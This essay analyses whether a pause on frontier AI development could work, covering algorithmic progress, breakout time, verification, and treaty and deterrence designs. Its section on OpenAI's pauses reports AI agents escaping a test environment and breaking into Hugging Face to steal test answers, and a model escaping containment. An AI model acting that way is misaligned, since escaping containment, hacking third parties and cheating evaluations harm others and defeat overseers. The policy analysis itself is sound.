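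Most estimates also understate progress in one way, because they largely miss improvements made after pretraining. According to Epoch AI, the first models trained to reason at length before answering gained about as much on some tests as a tenfold increase in training compute would have given them. One such invention during a pause would cut a hundredfold margin to tenfold. A cautious government should probably plan for training efficiency to improve by a factor of 3 to 10 each year, which would use up a hundredfold margin in two to four years.

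### Whether a pause would slow the gains

These calculations assume that methods would keep improving at the same rate during a pause. Supporters can reply that the pause would slow this improvement, because a cap would prevent both the large experiments researchers use to test ideas and the large training runs in which the best ideas help most.

The main evidence about large training runs comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. In Epoch AI's reading of their results, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient in a run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. The smaller improvements they tested, such as better ways to adjust the weights, together gave less than a tenfold gain and helped about equally at every size they tried.

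When the researchers extended the trend to the much larger training runs of 2023, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data accounted for 88 per cent of the gains they could explain (on a logarithmic scale). Much of what looked like a steady flow of inventions may therefore have come from using a few inventions at ever larger scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also concludes that the measured gains would have been far smaller if compute had not grown, and a fixed cap would stop that growth.

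But the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ operations, so the result depends on extrapolating the trend over several more factors of ten. They also left out improvements in training data, which may account for most of the recent progress. Epoch AI notes that models improved considerably in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if scale matters most.

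Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs. Ideas that work in small models often fail in large ones, so researchers have to test them at scale. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models progress in methods as depending on experimental compute alone, though partly for simplicity.

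A standard equation from the economics of innovation shows how much this could matter:

yearly improvement in A = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the efficiency of the methods, R is research effort (people and compute combined), and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and a larger β means new ideas get harder to find more quickly. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. If effort stopped growing, efficiency would still improve, but more and more slowly. A hundredfold gain would take 4.2 years if efficiency kept tripling each year. With effort held constant, it would take about 90 years if there were no duplication (λ = 1) and about 16 if λ were 0.5. If efficiency had been rising tenfold a year before effort stopped growing, it would take about 7 years with λ at 1 and 3.6 with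 λ at 0.5.

A pause that froze research effort could last much longer than the simple formula implies. But a cap on large training runs would not freeze that effort, because companies could still hire more people, buy more chips and run more experiments below the cap.

Barnett's 2025 paper suggests that experiments small enough to be allowed under a cap on training compute would be productive. He catalogued 36 improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute needed to develop each. Researchers limited to eight H100 chips could have developed about half of them. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine, which is 1/25,000 of what a cap of 10²⁴ operations would allow.

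These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so they understate the total effort. The requirements are growing about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett thinks a cap of 10²⁴ might start to slow new inventions by about 2028. But researchers short of compute would look harder for methods that need little of it.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Inventing the transformer took little compute, but most of its benefit came later, in large training runs. A cap on training would therefore limit the benefits people get from new methods more than it would limit the discovery of those methods. Anyone who broke the cap could then gain the benefits of all the methods discovered under it at once.

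### Research done by AI

A pause like the one Scher and colleagues propose would leave existing models in use, and these already help with the research to improve their successors. If they doubled the speed of that research, a margin of 4.2 years would shrink to 2.1.

AI that does research could also speed up its own improvement, as better models find methods that produce still better ones. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with an index that combines many tests, on which the best models scored about 165 in September 2026. They calculate that for this loop to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each extra point would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 per cent since early 2025, using a survey in which Anthropic's staff probably overstated how much AI helped them. The loop therefore seems too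 weak at present, but it is getting stronger.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that for progress to keep accelerating, AI has to take over more kinds of research task, and each chip has to yield more research on the tasks AI can already do. AI seems to be taking over new kinds of task fast enough. The improvement in research per chip is borderline, with an estimated return of 1.07 (anything above 1 is enough) and a plausible range of 0.45 to 2.52. Progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of his simulations. The largest unknown was again how fast efficiency improves. Progress never kept accelerating in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, but it did in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

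Tadepalli's model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which a pause would deliberately create. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises another reason for doubt, which is that even millions of AI researchers would have trouble dividing up their work and combining the results.

A cap would also interrupt the loop for a while. Any new model developers could legally train would at first be weaker than the best existing ones, so it would be no better at research. The loop could restart once improved methods made up the difference, and the cap would then erode faster than at any of the constant rates in the table.

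### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a party that starts violating a limit would need to obtain the forbidden capability. In the nuclear case, officials usually mean the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the 2015 nuclear agreement, American officials estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months. The agreement aimed to extend it to at least a year so that other governments could notice and respond. Iran agreed to remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges, keep no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium, and limit its research on faster centrifuges. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran then expanded its programme. In early 2023, an American official estimated the breakout time at about 12 days.

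For AI, part of the breakout time is the length of the forbidden training run. A hidden site with 10,000 chips, for example, would need 289 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. If training became three times as efficient each year, then after two years the same site could train an equally capable model in 32 days without adding any chips. If it became ten times as efficient each year, the run would take three days.

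In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that states might stockpile chips before a pause. Ten times as many chips would cut training time by up to 90%.

Existing weights also shorten the time a limit would hold, because a violator could train an existing model further instead of starting again. In this respect they resemble partly enriched uranium. Most of the work of making weapons-grade uranium is done by the time it reaches 20 per cent enrichment, which is why Iran's stock at 60 per cent worried inspectors so much. Inspectors can watch a country dilute its uranium or ship it abroad, but Barnett considers verifying that weights have been deleted an unsolved problem. The weights of the largest open models fill only about a terabyte, and developers make many copies during ordinary training.

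Saved research is the hardest part to measure. A laboratory could keep a promising method secret until the pause ended or its government decided to cheat. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods may look useless in small runs and become valuable only in large ones, so even an honest laboratory might not know how short the breakout time had become.

Iran's breakout time changed mostly when Iran installed centrifuges or accumulated uranium, and inspectors could measure both. For AI, breakout time can also fall when someone finds a better training method. Governments could lengthen it again by allowing fewer chips or withdrawing the most capable existing models, but they would have to guess how much restriction was enough.

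### A surge when the pause ends

Critics also fear a "compute overhang", which Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* explains in its account of a 2023 debate. Chips would keep improving during a pause, and companies would use several years of progress at once when it ended. Gradual progress gives developers a chance to find problems in weaker models first. They could lose that chance if a sudden jump produced a model far beyond anything they had studied.

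How far AI training could jump when a pause ends depends on what the pause covers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3 times a year. If that continued for four years and training methods became three times as efficient each year, the largest possible training run would have nearly 10,000 times as much effective computing power as before the pause. If governments stopped chip production but methods still tripled in efficiency each year, the factor would be 81. If chip production stopped and methods became only 1.5 times as efficient each year, it would be about 5.

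Governments could avoid most of the surge by raising the cap in small steps and testing the models at each one. But they could do this only if the pause ended in an orderly way. Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the debate, expected pressure to lift it quickly as countries outside it caught up. If a pause collapsed because someone had cheated, every country would probably train the largest model it could.

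The surge is therefore a stronger argument against a pause that covers only training than against one that also covers chips and research. If developers used the four years to find reliable ways to control AI, the surge would also be less dangerous than the same progress without a pause.

### Falling thresholds, chip caps and limits on research

Governments could lower the cap as methods improve. If they cut it threefold each year and methods also improved threefold each year, legal models would never get closer to the dangerous level. If methods improved tenfold each year instead, the hundredfold margin would last 3.8 years, compared with two years under a fixed cap.

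To lower the cap at the right pace, someone would have to measure how quickly training methods were improving, and current estimates vary too widely to determine that pace. Measuring the methods that work best at large scale would require training runs that the cap forbids. Daley expects political fights over when better methods have made a threshold obsolete, and a falling cap would create an occasion for one every year.

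A falling cap also becomes harder to enforce. If it were cut threefold each year, it would fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² operations in 4.2 years. A cluster of 16 chips, which Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, can reach that lower cap in 18 days. Developers might also spread one training run across many small clusters, and 625 clusters of that size hold as many chips as the hidden site described above. In a 2026 paper, Barnett suggests limiting the memory in unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but accepts that a competent violator might hide the traffic. He thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a dangerous model.

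A cap on chip production is easier to check than a limit on training, because few factories make advanced chips. It would keep hidden stocks of chips from growing, reduce the surge in training when the limit ends, and slow research that depends on large experiments. But it would leave existing chips in place, and announcing it too far in advance would encourage countries to stockpile.

Neither measure stops methods from improving. Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. A few months is too pessimistic if the cap starts at a hundredth of the dangerous level, but about right if it starts at a half or a third. For a pause of five years or more, his conclusion that research limits would be needed holds for most of the estimates in the table.

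Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes AI generally more capable or that makes the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that approved training runs used only approved methods. An unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research, but this check would catch only people who used their discoveries in a monitored run.

Nuclear control has mostly avoided this problem because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall threefold each year. Inspectors can concentrate on the material and leave most physicists alone. The limits on Iranian centrifuge research are an exception, but that research needed machines that inspectors could see. AI research may need only a few chips and a good idea. Nine of the 36 improvements in Barnett's catalogue took a negligible number of operations, although some of them needed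 many chips at once.

A pause of a year or two could therefore rely mainly on counting chips and monitoring large data centers, much as nuclear inspectors track nuclear material and monitor facilities. A longer pause would increasingly depend on knowing what researchers were working on, which inspectors have been unable to establish reliably in biology. Limits on human researchers would also become less effective as AI systems did more of the research.

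Limits on research could be useful without being perfect. If they cut the yearly gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, a hundredfold margin would last about seven years longer. But *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) finds that developers with small budgets still catch up in the long run unless shared progress stops completely. Much of that progress now appears in open papers, so a long pause would have to restrict what scientists may publish as well as secret projects.

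## The argument that a long pause is infeasible, premise by premise

Critics often say that a long pause could never happen, whatever its merits. Whether they are right depends on what they mean by a pause, because people use the word for three different things:

- In a unilateral pause, one company or country stops on its own.
- In a coordinated slowdown, several developers agree to improve their models more slowly, but all of them keep training.
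- In a treaty halt, governments ban training above some limit and enforce the ban until they agree that it is safe to continue.

Slowing AI development to half speed for two years would delay a dangerous model by one year, as would a one-year halt. The halt is easier to monitor because any large training run would violate it, whereas monitoring a slowdown requires judging whether permitted runs are producing progress too quickly. But a country that suspects cheating has less to fear during a slowdown, because its own developers are still working.

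### The staff letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

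The letter now has 1,386 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Early figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* suggest that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

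The letter's signatories asked for the means to slow down, but did not ask anyone to do so yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thought the letter was too soft. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2 per cent or a 90 per cent chance of collapse, someone would close it immediately.

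The companies have since agreed to use the word "pacing", but they agree less on a policy. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but in the same statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, they called it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

### OpenAI's two pauses

A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. In August, OpenAI announced its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good answers, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while staff did smaller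 tests. New monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Axios also reported that neither company was stopping.

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports a second pause, after a research model got out of a restricted training environment on 20 September. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, according to its November account.

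Both pauses were real sacrifices, and they undermine the claim that no company will ever stop alone. But they lasted about two weeks and 11 days, and OpenAI itself decided when to end each one. A company can stop for two weeks without falling behind its competitors, so the pauses are weak evidence about whether it would stop for a year.

### The American and Chinese governments

On 14 September, ten days before President Xi Jinping was due to meet President Trump, both governments dismissed the idea of a slowdown. Trump wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president. China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). The same report says that calls for a slowdown look to people in China like an attempt to preserve the American lead.

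The meeting went better than those statements suggested. The United States said the two countries had agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, said they had already held a first round of talks, would hold another in November and had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. He wanted them to install "guardrails and brakes" together, according to *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). In mid-November the Chinese foreign ministry again called for international cooperation on AI governance, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026).

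Trump's position has also softened a little. Reuters reported in early November that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But two weeks later, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

Neither government has publicly offered to limit training. They now have a way to talk about it, which may matter eventually, but agreement on nuclear weapons came slowly. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972.

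### Amodei's change of view

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that stopping AI development, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable. If one company stopped, others would build the same systems nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop when the technology was so valuable and nobody could enforce a deal. He preferred to deny those countries advanced chips and use the resulting lead to develop AI more carefully.

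Around the middle of the year, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that governments test frontier models much as aviation regulators test aircraft, with the power to block a release. He thought AI might soon need stricter treatment, more like that of "weaponizable nuclear materials", but he did not want to propose this before the evidence supported it. By then Anthropic had called for a way to coordinate a global pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

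In September, Amodei changed his mind about slowing down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved so badly that he thought similar but more capable agents could have caused a catastrophe. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. He also argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the risks of later models from the weak ones they had then.

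Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on limits to the speed of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting training. In November, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but he proposed a law that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

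Amodei has therefore given up the claim that nobody can slow AI substantially, but not the claim that nobody can stop it. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects that Anthropic is currently winning the race and should not set its pace. A slowdown that kept every company in its present position would suit the leader. China has a similar complaint about the United States, and Amodei's plan does not resolve it, because he wants cooperation on safety while American export controls stay in place. His interest in the outcome is a reason to check his argument, but does not make it wrong.

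### The argument in four premises

Put in general terms, the case that a long pause is infeasible runs as follows:

1. A lasting pause needs agreement between rivals.
2. Rivals will not agree without verification.
3. Nobody can verify limits on a general-purpose technology.
4. AI is so valuable that governments would break an agreement even if they signed one.

The first three premises together imply that there will be no agreement, and the fourth implies that any agreement would collapse. A supporter of a long pause therefore has to answer the fourth premise and at least one of the first three.

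### Whether a pause needs rivals to agree

People who want a halt have provided some of the best evidence that a partial pause would let other developers catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

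These estimates may be too short, because the followers' progress depends partly on the leader. Chinese companies train their models on the output of American ones, rent American-owned chips and buy smuggled ones. The United States could cut off much of this help when it paused, and its lead might then last a year or two. But China would see this as an embargo and have even more reason to build its own supply chain.

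Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang reject the premise more directly in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that rivals can restrain one another with threats, without an agreement. Their proposal might deter a sudden bid for dominance, but it would not produce a pause, for reasons given below.

The premise therefore holds for a pause of more than about two years, but not every country has to agree at the start. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with, because other countries would follow.

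### Whether rivals would agree without verification

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the obvious reason to insist on verification. AI companies seem to want it too. Nolan reports experts as saying that the companies would like government-backed guidance for confirming that a slowdown is happening and holding every company to the same rules.

But rivals have sometimes paused before agreeing on inspections. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958, while their negotiators still disagreed about inspections, and none tested again for nearly three years. This is a closer precedent for an AI pause than the biological weapons ban, because all three governments badly wanted better weapons and each gave up a way of getting them.

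The moratorium on nuclear testing ended on 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing with almost no warning. The Soviets set off dozens of explosions in the next few months, including the largest in history. Their scientists must have been preparing while the moratorium was still in force. The United States was less ready and began with small underground tests two weeks later. An AI developer could likewise prepare in secret for the end of a pause.

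Compliance with the nuclear test pause could also be partly verified, because only small underground tests were easy to hide. An unverified AI pause would be less protected against cheating, although a company could hardly sell a much better model without anyone noticing.

Two rivals might therefore start a pause without inspectors and keep it going for a year or two. A slowdown could last longer, because a country that discovered cheating would not have to restart its AI industry from nothing. The premise is much stronger for a halt of five or ten years, because each government would know that its rival had plenty of time to prepare.

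### Whether anyone can verify limits on a general-purpose technology

Vaynman and Volpe make the best case that nobody can verify compliance, arguing that inspectors who could recognise a military AI system would also see too many other secrets. The most practical reply is Choussat and Khoja's proposal to put American and Chinese auditors inside AI companies.

A limit on large training runs avoids much of the problem, because monitors could probably check it by counting chips and measuring power. The premise is therefore too strong for large runs, but nearly right for small secret ones and for the use of existing models.

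Unfortunately, the companies are now most worried about automated AI development, which falls in the second group. The signatories of the July letter want to pace it, but a power meter may not be able to distinguish it from ordinary use of a model. Limiting its pace would require monitors inside the company.

Amodei's evaluators would have this kind of access. He compares them with the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the idea in September and has begun working with evaluators. He says a White House accord on superintelligence has recommended similar steps across the industry. If the arrangement works, it will show that outsiders can follow AI research closely without stopping it, but not that China would trust evaluators who report to Americans or that an American company would admit Chinese ones.

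### Whether AI is too valuable to give up

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that armed forces want the capabilities that are meant to trigger a halt, such as hacking. The economic stakes are also large, as about 40 per cent of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios.

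Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, gives the best reply in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She argues that people too readily assume that AI development is an arms race, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. If racing could kill everyone, that assumption may be false.

A simple example shows when. Suppose winning the race is worth 10 to a country, losing it costs 10, and an AI disaster costs every country 100. If both countries race, each is equally likely to win. Let *a* be the chance of disaster if one country races and *b* the chance if both do. The first country's average results are:

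| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0 | −10 − 100*a* |
| It races | 10 − 100*a* | −100*b* |

If *a* is 5 per cent and *b* is 10 per cent, the country does better in both columns by racing. Its rival reasons the same way, so both race and end up with −10 instead of 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios describes, and an agreement would need strong penalties to hold.

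If *a* is 15 per cent and *b* is 20 per cent, racing against a paused rival becomes worse than pausing, with a payoff of −5. Racing against a racing rival is still better than falling behind, at −20 instead of −25. Each country would then want to pause as long as it was confident that the other had paused too, so a pause would depend mainly on verification and less on penalties.

The premise therefore depends on how dangerous leaders believe AI is. Many of the people building frontier AI now seem to think the danger is high, but the two governments have not said anything comparable in public. If one leader believed the higher figures and the other the lower ones, the less worried leader would have a reason to cheat. A serious accident could make both leaders more worried, and a year without one could make them less so.

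### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI is mainly an argument against the claim that nobody can verify a halt. It would limit training and research and set up a register of chips, starting with a search for existing ones by intelligence agencies and police. Owners would have to move any group of more than 16 chips (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) into monitored buildings. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could replace some of their visits.

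The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit other powers. Countries that joined would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that refused would face export controls, and developers that kept working towards superintelligence would face sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could disrupt those developers' projects.

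This enforcement would probably work against a small country that needs imported chips, but it would be much weaker against either founder, China or the United States. If one of them cheated, the other could complain to a council on which the violator held one of the two seats, much as the Soviet Union could veto complaints about biological weapons. In practice, the main penalty would be that the other country would resume training too.

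The halt would also last a long time, potentially decades. Scher and colleagues would lift it only under conditions such as a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. Over that time, the halt would come to depend mostly on its limits on research, which are the least reliable part of the design. Scher and colleagues concede that progress in AI would weaken their agreement and that governments do not yet have the political will for it. Their proposal is still the most complete answer to people who say that nobody has explained how a halt would work.

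### A cap on new data centre power

A simpler design would cap the electricity that new AI data centres may use. Inspectors could check the cap from outside, which counters the claim that limits are unverifiable. Companies could also keep using the data centres they have, which partly counters the claim that AI is too valuable to restrict. The American bill for a data centre moratorium would go further and stop the construction of large data centres.

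A cap on power for AI data centres would slow AI without stopping it. Suppose governments froze the total supply for four years, while new chips did 40 per cent more work per watt each year. Owners who kept replacing old chips could nearly quadruple their computing power. Without the cap, the world's stock of computing power would grow more than a hundredfold in that time if it kept growing by a factor of 3.3 each year. Better training methods would also keep increasing what existing sites could do under the cap.

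The bill's size limit leaves another gap. A data centre just below 20 megawatts could hold about 20,000 H100s, which could reach 10²⁶ operations in less than five months at the speed assumed earlier. Builders would have good reason to put up many sites just below the limit.

If the United States alone adopted a cap, companies would build elsewhere, so a cap meant to last for years would also need an international agreement. A cap does have a political advantage over other designs, because many people already dislike data centres. Amodei sees this hostility largely as an outlet for wider economic fears. If he is right, support for a cap might fade once people felt more secure about their jobs.

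### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that a treaty halt could work, because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They propose a substitute, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on nuclear deterrence. If one country made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with spying and covert tampering, move on to cyberattacks and eventually bomb the data centres. Knowing this, no country would try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think AI projects are so vulnerable to sabotage that the great powers already deter one another in this way, and they want governments to make the threat clearer and build data centres away from cities.

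The idea is appealing because it needs little trust. A country would only have to satisfy itself that a rival's project was dangerous, without proving a violation to anyone else. If Amodei is right that a three-year lead would be decisive, rivals would also have a strong motive to carry out the threat. AI's great value makes a treaty hard to keep, but it also makes this threat more believable.

But nuclear deterrence relies on an event that nobody can miss. AI improves gradually, so a government might not know when ordinary competition had become a bid for dominance. Each country could keep developing AI until just before it expected an attack, without anyone knowing where that threshold was. This could lead to a nervous race instead of a pause. Countries might also hide or scatter their data centres to protect them, which would make any later agreement harder to verify.

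Attacking a nuclear-armed country's data centres could also start a war. The MIRI agreement is backed by a similar threat, but its members would have agreed beforehand on what counts as a violation and would try sanctions first.

### The benefits a pause would delay

The ban on biological weapons did not harm patients, because it did not restrict medicine. A halt to frontier AI, however, would probably delay some treatments. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

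Suppose better AI would prevent 2 million deaths a year and a pause delayed this by five years. The delay would result in 10 million deaths, or about 0.12 per cent of the world's population. On average, the pause would still save more living people than it killed if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.12 percentage points. If AI would prevent 20 million deaths a year, the threshold rises to 1.2 points.

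Either figure is harder to reach than it will seem to supporters who put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent or more. The pause itself would have to lower the risk by that much, and it might not lower it at all if researchers wasted the time or cheats ignored the pause. The estimate of the benefits is just as uncertain, because existing models would stay in use and doctors and scientists have barely begun to take advantage of them.

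Delay could make some dangers worse. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give the people who protect computer systems an advantage over attackers. During a pause, downloadable models could catch up with the ones companies keep under guard, and attackers would then have tools nearly as good. But defenders would no longer face stronger attack tools every few months, and would have time to fix the weaknesses they had already found.

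### The power of whoever monitors a pause

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so its members never had to worry about inspectors becoming too powerful. A body that enforced a long AI pause could know where nearly all the world's AI chips were and decide who could use them for training. If it also enforced limits on research, it would question scientists and judge which ideas they could pursue, whereas the IAEA has no comparable power over physicists.

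The danger would grow if the body imposing the pause could approve exceptions, because whoever controlled it could let a favoured company or army train a better model while everyone else waited. Amodei worries that AI will become too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies. This worry supports restraint, but it applies equally to the body that would impose that restraint.

The US government has already used this kind of power without clear rules. In the two months before the July letter, the Trump administration restricted some frontier models and released others selectively, with little explanation, according to Nolan. Anthropic had to withdraw two models for several weeks. An international body could be more predictable if its members wrote its powers down in advance. Amodei suggests limiting the government's domestic testing to four named risks and adding protection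 against political favouritism, and a treaty could include both provisions.

A narrow agreement would carry much less of this danger. Monitors who only recorded power use at large sites would learn little about individuals and would have no say over research. The danger is greatest in a halt meant to last for decades, because it would need the most intrusive checks.

Someone also has to decide when a halt ends. If both the United States and China had to agree to lift it, either could prolong it to keep the other from moving ahead, even after researchers had solved the original problem. One remedy is to let the halt expire every two years unless both governments renew it. But developers would then know when it might end, and could stockpile chips and methods in advance.
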